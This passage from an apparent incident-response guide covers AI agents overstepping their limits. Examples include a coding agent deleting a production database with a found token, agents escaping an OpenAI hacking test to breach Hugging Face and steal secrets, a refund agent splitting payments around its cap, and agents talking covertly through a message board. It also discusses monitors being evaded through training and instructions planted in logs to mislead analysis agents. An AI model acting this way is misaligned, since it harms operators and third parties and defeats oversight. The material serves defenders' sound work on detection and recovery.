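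Hugging Face advises other defenders to vet a capable model that they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident. It adds that this advice is not an argument against safety filters on commercial models. The vetting should include a trial on realistic attack logs, because a model that answers general security questions may still refuse to read exploit code. A small company without suitable hardware could ask whether its incident response firm has such a model.

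The disclosure gives no error rate for the analysis. A company could estimate one by having a person check a random 300 of the 17,000 events. If the model had classified all 300 correctly, its error rate would probably be below 1%. That could still mean as many as 170 mistakes across all the events, so a person should also check every event that determines whom to notify. The logs also contain text that the intruder wrote, which could include instructions planted to mislead the analysis agents. Planted instructions sometimes misled the models in Barnes's OpenSec tests, so the analysis agents should have read-only access.

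Hugging Face could not tell from the logs whose agents these were. When it published its notice on July 16, it didn't know which model had powered the attack, and thought it could have been either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The agents turned out to belong to OpenAI, which was testing them.

### Whom to tell, and by when

Under the October practices, operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target. They should share timelines and transcripts with those organisations' responders. They should also meet their legal reporting duties, including those to CISA and law enforcement, and then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses. These voluntary reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions and list the systems it compromised.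 The public should get details as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA.

That is not a deadline. Several laws do set deadlines, but mainly for reports to governments. These are the periods in the texts as first adopted:

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable general models, to the EU's AI Office | The Act requires a report without undue delay; the code sets 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, but signing the code is voluntary |
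| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 33 | Organisations responsible for personal data, to a data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach, where feasible | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
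| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours | No, from January 1, 2027 |

Legislators have since amended some of these rules or proposed to, so a company should check the current text before relying on a number.

The AI Act's Article 55 and the two state laws cover developers of very capable models, so none of them applies to the online shop. The GDPR may apply if the shop has European customers. Its definition of a breach includes accidental destruction of personal data, so the agent that deleted 2,000 customer records in an earlier example could trigger the 72-hour deadline even with no intruder. California's definition is much narrower. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent reading internal files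 on a government server would probably not count.

These gaps leave developers a lot of discretion. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that the company knew but chose not to disclose it, later saying it was not a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* adds that OpenAI said nobody had a clear standard for reporting misalignment (behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or limits), although the company had signed the EU code in full. The code has reporting rules, but they cover serious incidents, and taking over a wiki that nobody was using may not count as one.

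OpenAI has since written its own rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it published on September 16 with six reports of concerning behaviour. Any employee can flag a case for investigation. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish within six business days when a case is ready and within 12 when it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those that affect third parties, have no fixed timetable. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident would have been one of them. When a case affects third parties, OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible.

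Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal by the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Participating companies would have to disclose certain agent mishaps and preserve detailed records of them.

### Four measures of investigation and disclosure

| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
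|---|---|---|
| Actions attributed | Out-of-scope actions linked to an agent, a run and a credential / all out-of-scope actions found | Leaves out actions nobody found |
| Time to a confirmed account of impact | From detection until investigators have checked the list of affected systems, data and people against the receiving systems' logs | A team can declare its account confirmed too early |
| Time to notify victims | From the first harmful action against a victim until that victim's responders read the notice | An average leaves out victims whom nobody has told |
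| Completeness of disclosure | Items fully answered / items on a fixed list | Gives a version number the same weight as the root cause |

If the shop finds 50 out-of-scope actions and attributes 46 of them, the first measure is 92%. The other four deserve more attention than the percentage because a second agent that is still running could have taken them. If the team adds to its account of the incident after confirming it, it should report the date of the last correction as well as the date it first confirmed the account. Otherwise, it has an incentive to confirm the account before it has finished investigating.

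To make the disclosure complete, the team needs to decide what it will cover before writing it. A reasonable list would include the dates, the systems and data affected, the agent's actions, the credentials it used, the model and version, the root cause, and the repairs. The first four matter most to a victim, so the team can report them separately.

### 84 days to notify Australia

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an internal agent the task of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on almost 100 pages of documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes how the agent first failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, which administers the Medicare health scheme. There it retrieved both public and non-public data. The time until someone took the portal offline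 divides as follows, in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

| Period | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known record of the breach at OpenAI | June 19, about 04:30 | August 12 at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI has documented it but not told Australia | August 12 at the latest | September 10, 02:42 | At least 29 days |
| OpenAI's email sits unread | September 10, 02:42 | September 11, 14:12 | 35.5 hours |
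| Services Australia checks the claim while the portal stays online | September 11, 14:12 | September 15, 18:00 | About 4 days |

*Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) counts from June 18, the US date, which gives the widely quoted 84 days. The count is 83 days by Australian dates. The time to notify was about 84 and a half days if measured until someone read the email.

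Most deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so they would not have shortened the first 54 days. OpenAI found the breach only through a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Such deadlines could have shortened the second period. A 15-day limit counted from August 12 would have expired on August 27, two weeks before the email, and a 72-hour limit would have expired on August 15.

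OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public. Its subject was a "security vulnerability", although the text explained that a model had read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server. Notifying a victim differs from reporting a flaw because the victim of a break-in has to search its logs at once, while someone who finds a flaw that nobody has exploited can often wait quietly for the owner to fix it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws in other people's software, lists credible evidence of active exploitation among the grounds for disclosing early.

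Assistant minister Andrew Charlton said that notices must be timely, complete and sent to the right address, and that OpenAI's was not, according to the Russian news site The Insider, which was relaying the Australian broadcaster ABC. The government is partly to blame for the last of these, since a minister acknowledged that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracts hoaxes. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar advises companies to put notification terms in their contracts with agent vendors. This would not help an organisation that has never dealt with the developer. Such an organisation needs a published security contact that somebody also reads at weekends.

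By the time a victim is notified, its evidence may also have been deleted. A system that keeps logs for 90 days would have started deleting its June 19 entries on September 17, two days after Services Australia confirmed the flaw. According to the same article, Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. If those companies kept logs for only 90 days, they would no longer have had any from the time of the breaches.

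### Manifold's ledger of 59 incidents

The fullest public count of disclosures comes from Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold's ledger held 59 incidents as of October 30, 2026, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. Each involved harmful actions that the agent's operator did not intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the incidents (about 14) came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% (about seven) came with the exact model and version. Manifold also found that companies had not fully disclosed 92% of the core details about the agents' setup, such as system prompts and reasoning settings.

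Manifold benefits if the problem looks serious, but selection bias is a bigger concern. The ledger can include only incidents that became public, and NDTV reports that OpenAI acknowledged some of its own incidents only after outsiders had reported them. Recent cases also lower the median, because an incident that began on September 1 could be in the October 30 ledger only if it became public within 59 days. Incidents from the same week that take longer to disclose are still missing. If undisclosed incidents are counted as slow, the true median is therefore probably longer than 70 days.

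The completeness figures also need caution, because a company may have a good reason to omit an item. It may not know the root cause yet, or may withhold a system prompt because it would help attackers. A disclosure that gives the reason is more useful than one that leaves the item out without explanation, and a score should distinguish between them.

### Early notice or an accurate one

Hal Lonas of the identity-verification company Trulioo told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years", though he accepts that companies need time to fix weaknesses and establish the facts. A presentation on the work of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. A hasty notice can name the wrong system, so a victim may take a service offline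 unnecessarily.

A victim needs different information from the public. It needs to know which system the agent entered, when and how, so that it can save its logs and close the security hole. The operator can often find this in the trajectory on the first day. If it waits until it has established the root cause, the victim's logs may expire, whereas it can correct a mistake in an early notice in the next message. The operator should therefore send a short private notice almost at once, marking each statement as confirmed, probable or unknown and giving a date for the next update.

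The public account can wait until the victim has fixed the vulnerability. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, likewise told IT Brew that developers may need to contact those who use the software before going public. Services Australia wanted more control, and its security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. A short delay on those terms is reasonable, but an indefinite delay would keep the information from other organisations that run the same software or that the same agent may have visited.

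Hugging Face published its notice the same week it detected the intrusion, while it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data. It disclosed this in the notice and advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. Users could take both steps without knowing which model was behind the attack.

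## Undoing the damage and deciding when to restart

Once investigators have listed what the agent changed, the team can start repairing the damage. It then has to decide whether to restart the agent. That decision needs separate evidence, because repairing the damage doesn't stop the agent from causing it again.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

| Kind of action | Example from the online shop | Repair | What remains |
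|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent changes a delivery address, and the team notices before anything ships | Put the old address back | Nothing |
| Compensable | The agent charges a customer twice | Refund the second charge | The customer went a few days without the money |
| Irreversible | The agent emails the customer list to a stranger | Warn the customers and ask the stranger to delete the list | The stranger may keep a copy |

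TechRadar describes a fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police. This incident belongs in the last row. A correction can fix the police's records but can't recover any hours officers spent on the tip.

An action can move from one row to another as time passes. Suppose the agent changes the price of an $80 jacket to $8 at 10:00. Until somebody buys one, the shop can undo the change by restoring the price. By 10:30, 40 customers have paid, and the shop has to either honour the price, which costs it $2,880, or cancel the orders and apologise. Once the jackets have shipped, the shop can no longer cancel the orders.

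### Snapshots, compensating actions and delayed commitment

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Restoring it undoes everything the agent did afterwards, including changes nobody has found yet, but it also undoes everyone else's work. With one snapshot every 24 hours, a restore loses about 12 hours of work on average and 24 at worst, if the team notices the damage at once.

Suppose the shop notices the $8 jacket at 13:00 and restores its database to 09:59. This corrects the price but also erases three hours of orders. The payment company still has those customers' money, and the warehouse still has instructions to ship their parcels, because the rollback didn't reach the other systems that had already acted on the shop's data. The shop would do better to copy only the old price from the snapshot and deal with the 40 jacket orders one by one.

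A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one, as a refund offsets a charge. The team can prepare by listing a compensating action for each tool call the agent may make and noting which calls have none. During a repair, the team usually works backwards through the agent's actions, recording each step so that a retry doesn't refund the same customer twice. A separate program is a safer choice for making repairs than the agent itself, which would need extra permissions, such as permission to cancel orders, and could misuse those too.

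With delayed commitment, a system accepts a request but waits before carrying it out. Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software and databases, now holds deletions for 48 hours. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes the company's aim as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". In Abdelwahab's simplified code, a request to delete a storage disk sets a deletion date and marks the disk, which leaves time for someone to cancel.

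A delay only helps if somebody notices the mistake before the delay ends. People notice within minutes when a live database disappears, but an agent could delete last year's tax records on Monday and nobody would miss them by Wednesday. A two-day delay would also mean that the shop kept customers' data for two days after they asked for its erasure, and customers would complain if every refund took that long.

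### Research on undo

In *GoEX* (2024), Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed building an undo feature into the software that runs an agent. They argued that people can judge an action more easily by seeing its result than by reading the code beforehand, so an agent could act first as long as a person could reverse the action. For actions that can't be reversed, they proposed limiting the possible damage in advance.

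Xiao and colleagues tested AIR, the 2026 system in which agents check and repair their own actions, by comparing agents that followed a remedy written by a developer with agents that had to work one out themselves. The household agent's repairs succeeded 92% of the time with a written remedy and 81% without one. The browser agent's repairs succeeded 98% of the time with a written remedy and 77% without one. Agents without a written remedy also took about 30% longer.

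The browser figures may exaggerate the gap. The 98% matches 43 repairs out of the 44 incidents AIR detected, while the 77% matches 36 out of all 47 incidents. Out of 47, AIR's share would be 91%. The advantage of a written remedy is still large enough to justify preparing one. People should write the remedy or at least check it, because some that GPT-5 wrote were impossible, such as restoring a file that no longer existed.

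Each rule that AIR writes to block similar plans took between 36 and 94 seconds on average, depending on the agent. To see whether these rules prevent repeats, Xiao and colleagues ran the same tasks three times and kept the rules from one round to the next:

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
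| Simulated household | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Web browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine rules stopped 54 incidents, so a rule covers more than the case that prompted it. But each round used the same tasks, and the paper notes that a different kind of risk usually needs a new rule. The zeros therefore show that AIR stops repeats of earlier incidents, but they are weak evidence that it stops new ones. The coding agent had no false-alarm test, so its nine rules may also block some useful work.

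### PocketOS: nine seconds and a three-month-old backup

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave a first-hand account of what happened on April 24, 2026:

1. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with a credential.
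2. Without asking anyone, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a storage disk at Railway.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also allowed deletions.
4. The agent made one call to Railway. Within nine seconds the production database was gone, along with the backups on the same volume.

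The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct reservations from calendars, emails and Stripe payment records. Customers who had joined in the past three months were missing from the restored database, but Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix.

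He wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered it. According to Abdelwahab, PocketOS got everything back, and Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery. Railway keeps extra copies at another site for disasters such as a data centre failure. A reply in its support forum, under *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, attributes the recovery to a snapshot. That reply was to a customer who had deleted data inside a database but left the volume in place, which it called a very different situation. A company should therefore check which kinds of deletion its host can undo.

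PocketOS could not have counted on recovering its data. On April 13, a direct call to Railway's API also deleted another customer's volume. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to volumes deleted on Railway's website. Railway extended the recovery period to direct API calls after the PocketOS incident.

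Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, and a faster response would not have helped:

| If this had been different | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Crane alerts Railway after one minute | No change, because the deletion finished in nine seconds |
| The token can only change web addresses | Railway refuses the deletion |
| The token works only in the staging environment | Railway refuses to delete the production volume |
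| Railway waits 48 hours before deleting | PocketOS cancels the deletion and loses nothing |
| PocketOS has a copy from the previous night at another company | It loses at most a day of bookings |

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a token with less access. Crane writes that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but admits that the website did not make the difference clear and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. Either way, trying to delete a dummy volume with the web-address token would have revealed the problem.

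Crane also quotes the agent's "confession", a list of the rules it had broken. A model produced that text after Crane asked for an explanation, so it is poor evidence of why the agent acted. The command and the token's permissions are better evidence, and both sides agree on them.

The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice and that the systems an agent acts on have to enforce the limits. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier case that supports him, in which a coding agent from Replit wiped data on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Crane suggests making users type a volume's name before deleting it, but this wouldn't stop an agent, which can also type the name. His alternative, approval by text message, is stronger as long as the agent can't read the messages.

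### From repair to restart

Under the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, operators should verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work. The shop can form a procedure for its refund agent by combining National Law Review's summary of these practices with points from earlier sections. In this example, the agent has split a $900 refund into three to get around its $500 limit.

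1. **Rebuild from verified versions.** The team reinstalls the harness, standing instructions and tool settings from copies that predate the first out-of-scope action. A copy from just before detection may already contain the agent's changes. The team also fixes any weakness the agent exploited, or reports it to whoever can.
2. **Clear altered memory.** Dehghantanha lists the places where an attack can persist, including an agent's memory, its document index, its workspace, other agents and the channel that delivers its updates. An agent that overreached unprompted may have left something in the same places, such as a note that splitting refunds works.
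3. **Replace credentials.** New tokens should have less access than the old ones wherever the agent never needed it.
4. **Test every control.** Someone tries a $501 refund, contacts an address that isn't on the permitted list, switches off a monitor and triggers the pause. Each attempt should fail or raise an alert as intended, and the logs should contain all of them.
5. **Replay the incident trajectory.** The team runs the recorded actions against simulated tools to see whether the new controls would have stopped them.
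6. **Restart in stages.** The agent begins with simulated refunds, then makes real ones that a person approves, then small ones by itself, and finally returns to its full limit.
7. **Record who accepted the remaining risk.** The record names the person, what is still unfixed, what would trigger another stop and when someone will review the decision.

The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies want agents to resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. At the shop that would be the director, since the payments manager is under pressure to clear the queue of refunds. (The next section covers an actual restart, on July 7, 2026, in the OpenAI and Hugging Face case.)

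The stages need enough runs to show whether the agent still overreaches. If it used to overreach in one run in 250 and the team has fixed nothing, there is a 67% chance that the next 100 runs will all be clean (0.996¹⁰⁰). It takes about 750 runs to bring the chance of an all-clean result down to 5%. Those runs also have to include refunds above the agent's limit, because that is when it overreached.

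### Why passing a replay proves little

After the incident, the shop adds a rule that caps total refunds for any one payment at $500. In the replay, the rule blocks the second $300 refund because it would bring the total to $600. The replay gives this result every time because the recorded calls never change.

A live agent may respond to the block by trying another route, such as refunding $500 and issuing the remaining $400 as store credit, or looking for an administrator's token. If a blocked agent does this half the time, and half of those attempts succeed, the rate of overreach falls from 0.4% of runs to 0.1%. At 1,000 runs a day, the shop would still have about one breach a day, despite a perfect replay score.

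A better test is to load the trajectory up to just before the first bad refund and let the agent choose its own next steps, as in the earlier experiment with the suspicious email. The agent can then react to the new rule. But even 200 trials from the same starting point cover only one situation.

The tester should vary the amounts, the wording of the request and the available tools to look for new routes to a forbidden outcome. The tester should count any such outcome, such as a customer receiving more than the limit, because a test that checks only for split refunds would miss the store credit. The team can then report separately whether the controls stopped the recorded incident and how often the agent broke its scope in new scenarios, for example in 3 of 300. The second result is more useful for deciding whether to restart.

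### Training-safe recovery

An incident during a model's training may also have changed the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives scores, and the training process adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an agent breaks out of its test environment, finds the answers and gets a high score, training will reward the break-out, and rebuilding the environment won't remove what the model has learned.

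According to National Law Review, the October practices therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", which should not reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident or make later harmful behaviour harder to detect. To meet the first condition, a developer could go back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the first rewarded break-out, then remove the affected runs from the training data and fix the environment before continuing. It should keep the later checkpoints as evidence, stored where no training run will use them.

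The condition on detection is harder to meet, because penalising every run that a monitor flags may only teach the model to hide its misbehaviour. Suppose agents misbehave in 100 of 10,000 runs and the monitor flags 90 of them. After retraining, it flags 9. Misbehaviour may have fallen to about 10 runs, or it may still occur in 100, with the monitor now missing 91. A developer can tell which has happened only with a check that played no part in training, such as a second monitor or people reading a random sample of runs.

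Companies that never train a model can have a smaller version of this problem. Some harnesses save successful runs and show them to the agent as examples. If the harness saved the split refund as a successful run, the agent may imitate it after the restart, so the shop should delete that example along with the altered memory.

### Measuring recovery

| Measure | Calculation | Invented example | Main weakness |
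|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes reversed | Harmful changes undone and checked / all harmful changes | 1,960 of 2,000 deleted records restored: 98% | Treats all changes as equally important |
| Data lost | Records, or hours of work, that no copy contains | 40 records from one morning | May change as more copies turn up |
| Time to verified safe service | From the first harmful action until normal service resumes and all restart tests have passed | 6 days | Rewards easy tests |
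| Recurrence after restart | Harmful events of the same kind / runs since the restart | 6 in 6,000 runs: 0.1% | Depends on what counts as the same kind |
| Patch half-life | Time until half of the affected systems have the fix | 3 days for 40 of 80 agents | Says nothing about the slowest systems |

The share of changes reversed has to be calculated out of all changes, including those that nobody can undo. Calculated this way, AIR's repair rate for the coding agent falls from 100% to 22%.

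The PocketOS incident shows that data loss and recovery time depend on when they are measured. The loss was three months of data on Saturday evening and apparently zero after Railway's recovery. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. By then, Crane's customers were working again from the old backup, but the missing data had not been restored. An incident report should therefore give separate times for the return of partial service, the recovery of all data and the end of testing.

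Recurrence should be measured as a rate, because an agent does less work during a staged restart. If the shop's agent had 48 harmful events in 12,000 runs before the incident and 6 in 6,000 afterwards, the number of events fell by 88%, but the rate fell by only 75%, from 0.4% to 0.1%.

Patch half-life matters when many agents share a fault. If the team fixes them at a steady proportional rate, the number still unfixed after *t* days is

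remaining = N × 2^(−t/h)

where *N* is the number affected and *h* the half-life. With 80 agents and a half-life of three days, 40 remain after three days, 20 after six and 5 after twelve. Those five may be the agents that nobody maintains, and any of them could hold an administrator's token. The date of the last fix therefore belongs next to the half-life.

### Mean time to durable improvement

*The Metric AI Security is Missing* (Moore, 2026) proposes measuring mean time to durable improvement (MTDI), which would cover both repair and prevention. Moore is chief security strategist at Exabeam, which sells software for monitoring agents' behaviour. He argues that mean time to respond is misleading for agents because it stops when service resumes, even if the agent still has the same excessive permissions and weak instructions. MTDI would also include the time spent analysing the causes, strengthening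 controls, reviewing permissions and checking the agent again, and would end only when the system is "safer than before".

Moore gives no formula and no data, but the obvious version for *n* incidents is

MTDI = (1/n) × Σ (bᵢ − dᵢ)

where *d* is the moment of detection and *b* the moment the system became safer. Finding *d* is easy. For *b*, the team needs evidence that the risk has fallen, and the result depends on how much evidence it asks for. Suppose the shop detects the split refund on March 1, its agent handles 100 requests a day, and it used to overreach in one run in 250:

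| The clock stops when | Date | Time to improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The new rule passes a replay | March 4 | 3 days |
| 750 clean runs show that the rate is probably below the old one | March 12 | 11 days |
| The shop has enough runs to detect a halving of the rate reliably | Early July | About 4 months |

The last row assumes roughly 12,000 runs after the fix and as many from before it for comparison. A company with 1,000 requests a day would collect the runs after the fix in 12 days, so its MTDI would look far better for an identical fix. Moore's own list of steps ends with checking that the behaviour "cannot be trivially repeated". A replay might satisfy that on March 4, but it is a much weaker standard than being safer than before. If the agent splits another refund in August, the improvement was not durable, and the team would have to revise a figure it had already reported.

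A team can therefore calculate MTDI only after it defines "safer" for itself. A workable definition would end the measurement once the agent has passed a written set of new scenarios and then completed a fixed number of real runs without repeating the incident. The team would have to publish both conditions and list the incidents still being timed, because an average of finished cases leaves out the hardest ones.

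Moore sensibly recommends keeping MTTR as a separate measure. He also tells security leaders to expect response times to get worse at first and to treat that as a sign of better visibility. He may be right in some companies, but slower responses can also mean the team is getting worse at its job. A manager can check recurrence and the share of planted actions the team catches. If neither improves while response times lengthen, better visibility is an unlikely explanation.

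## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident scored with these measures

In July 2026, agents left an OpenAI hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. Both companies have published detailed timelines, so outsiders can work out how long each took to notice the agents and stop them.

The test, called ExploitGym, requires an agent to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to have no internet access. They got software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own research network. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

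### Timeline, May to July 2026

Nearly all of these entries come from OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The July 13 end date for the attack comes from Hugging Face's July 27 timeline, which Schneier quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12, 17:06 | An agent leaves a note for other agents in Artifactory, which becomes an improvised message board |
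| May 26, 18:24 | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory. Around this time, an internal team sees an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access |
| June 26, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory |
| June 27 | An alert reports agents scanning the research network. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4, late | The agents' activity makes Artifactory unavailable |
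| July 5, 19:50 | Responders open a security incident and later that day take Artifactory offline |
| July 6, 01:16 | A rebuilt Artifactory comes online |
| July 7 | Security tests resume |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents obtain secrets from a Hugging Face production machine |
| July 11, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's machines |
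| July 13, 14:14 | Last recovered action of the attack |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI reports unusual account activity in Artifactory |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI blocks the test completely and tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
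| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

These dates give the following intervals:

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed internet access to OpenAI's detection | July 8, 00:06 | July 19, 12:03 | 11 days 12 hours |
| June alert to containment | June 27 | July 20 | 23 days |
| Restart to recurrence | July 7 | July 8, 00:06 | About a day at most |
| First theft from Hugging Face to OpenAI's detection | July 11, 04:38 | July 19, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
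| End of the attack to OpenAI's detection | July 13, 14:14 | July 19, 12:03 | 5 days 22 hours |

OpenAI therefore noticed nothing until almost six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The 23-day figure is counted to the containment date in the introduction to OpenAI's report. Counting to July 19, when runs were first stopped, gives 22 days.

### Four possible detection dates

OpenAI gives July 19 as the day it detected suspicious activity. But people at the company had seen parts of the same behaviour on three earlier occasions, and the time to detect depends on which of them counts:

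| What counts as detection | Date | Time since agents first reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| An internal team sees the message board and the forbidden internet access | Around May 26 | About 0 days |
| Responders investigate the network scan | June 27 | 32 days |
| Responders find the takeover of Artifactory | July 5 | 40 days |
| The alert that led OpenAI to stop the test | July 19 | 54 days |

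June 27 best fits the definition used in earlier sections, because that is when responders recognised that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. This was about a day after the agents had taken over Artifactory. That interval would look very good on a dashboard, but the failure was in the decision that followed.

The decision is easier to understand because ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so signs of hacking may have looked like the test working normally. A written scope would have helped, since the task was to exploit a particular program, not the research network. Pausing one test run wastes some computing time and causes a delay, so by the rule in the section on containment, even a small chance of a real problem would have justified a pause.

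IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) has the same emphasis, as does "time to conviction", a measure that the security company Recorded Future proposes in *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work*. Recorded Future gives no formula, but the obvious version runs from the first evidence until somebody is sure enough to act. For OpenAI that is 22 days, from June 27 to July 19, or 54 days if counted from the first sightings in May. The measure shows a delay that time to detect can hide. However, investigators have to judge afterwards which piece of evidence should have been enough, and hindsight makes early signs look clearer than they were. Recorded Future also sells software for connecting such signs.

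Information also got lost between the alerts. The June 27 responders knew about the message board, but OpenAI reports that its existence was not apparent to the leaders in charge of detection and response on July 5 and 6.

### A fast response and a recurrence within a day

OpenAI had a rebuilt Artifactory online 5 hours and 26 minutes after responders opened the incident on July 5. In that time or soon after, it saved the old storage as evidence, revoked the agents' credentials, removed a shared credential from new research jobs and blocked the vulnerable functions. On July 6 it reported the flaw to JFrog. On July 19, responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. The mean time to respond to these two alerts is 5.5 hours. The June 27 alert led to no containment, so the average would probably exclude it.

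The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. How badly this reflects on the July 5 response depends on what counts as the same kind of behaviour:

| What returned | When | Time since the rebuilt Artifactory came online |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access through Artifactory | July 8, 00:06 | 47 hours |
| The message board | July 8, 16:01 | 63 hours |
| Administrator access to Artifactory | July 13, 08:46 | 7 days 7 hours |
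| Administrator access through the original flaw | No known case | – |

The repair of the original flaw seems to have held. Agents tried again to become administrators on July 9 and failed, and when they succeeded four days later, they used a different vulnerability. A team that measured recurrence by vulnerability could therefore report none, even though containment, measured by outcome, failed almost at once. The first three times in the table also make the response look better than it was, because the security tests were off until July 7.

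Rebuilding Artifactory could not change what the model had learned. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against* (Willison, 2026), which summarises a conference talk by OpenAI, dates the start of the research model's training to June 11, when the first message board was still in use. OpenAI confirms that the agents that built the second board came from a model trained during that period. In one training run that contributed to the model, serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. The October practices therefore include training-safe recovery.

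Leftover files caused a similar problem. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found a signing key and code for using it, which earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage. They used both to become administrators again. OpenAI would have had to search for such leftovers before it could call the service clean.

The response on July 19 was quick by ordinary standards, but much of the damage to OpenAI's own network happened after the alert. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents read 956 secrets from the company's credential store, including some for its security monitoring. About an hour and a quarter later, they had full control of a machine outside their container. An automatic pause at 12:03 would probably have prevented both.

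### Hugging Face's weekend

Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The agents' last recovered action was on Monday at 14:14, and according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the security team had cut off network access by then. If the week began on Monday, the company detected the agents between 43 and 58 hours after they first took secrets from one of its machines. It contained them within 58 hours of that theft.

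The agents did most of their work before Monday. This is the daily count that noze takes from Hugging Face's timeline:

| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, July 9 | 3,779 | Setting up a base on outside machines |
| Friday, July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday, July 11 | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading |
| Sunday, July 12 | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials inside the network |
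| Monday, July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data and cleaning up |

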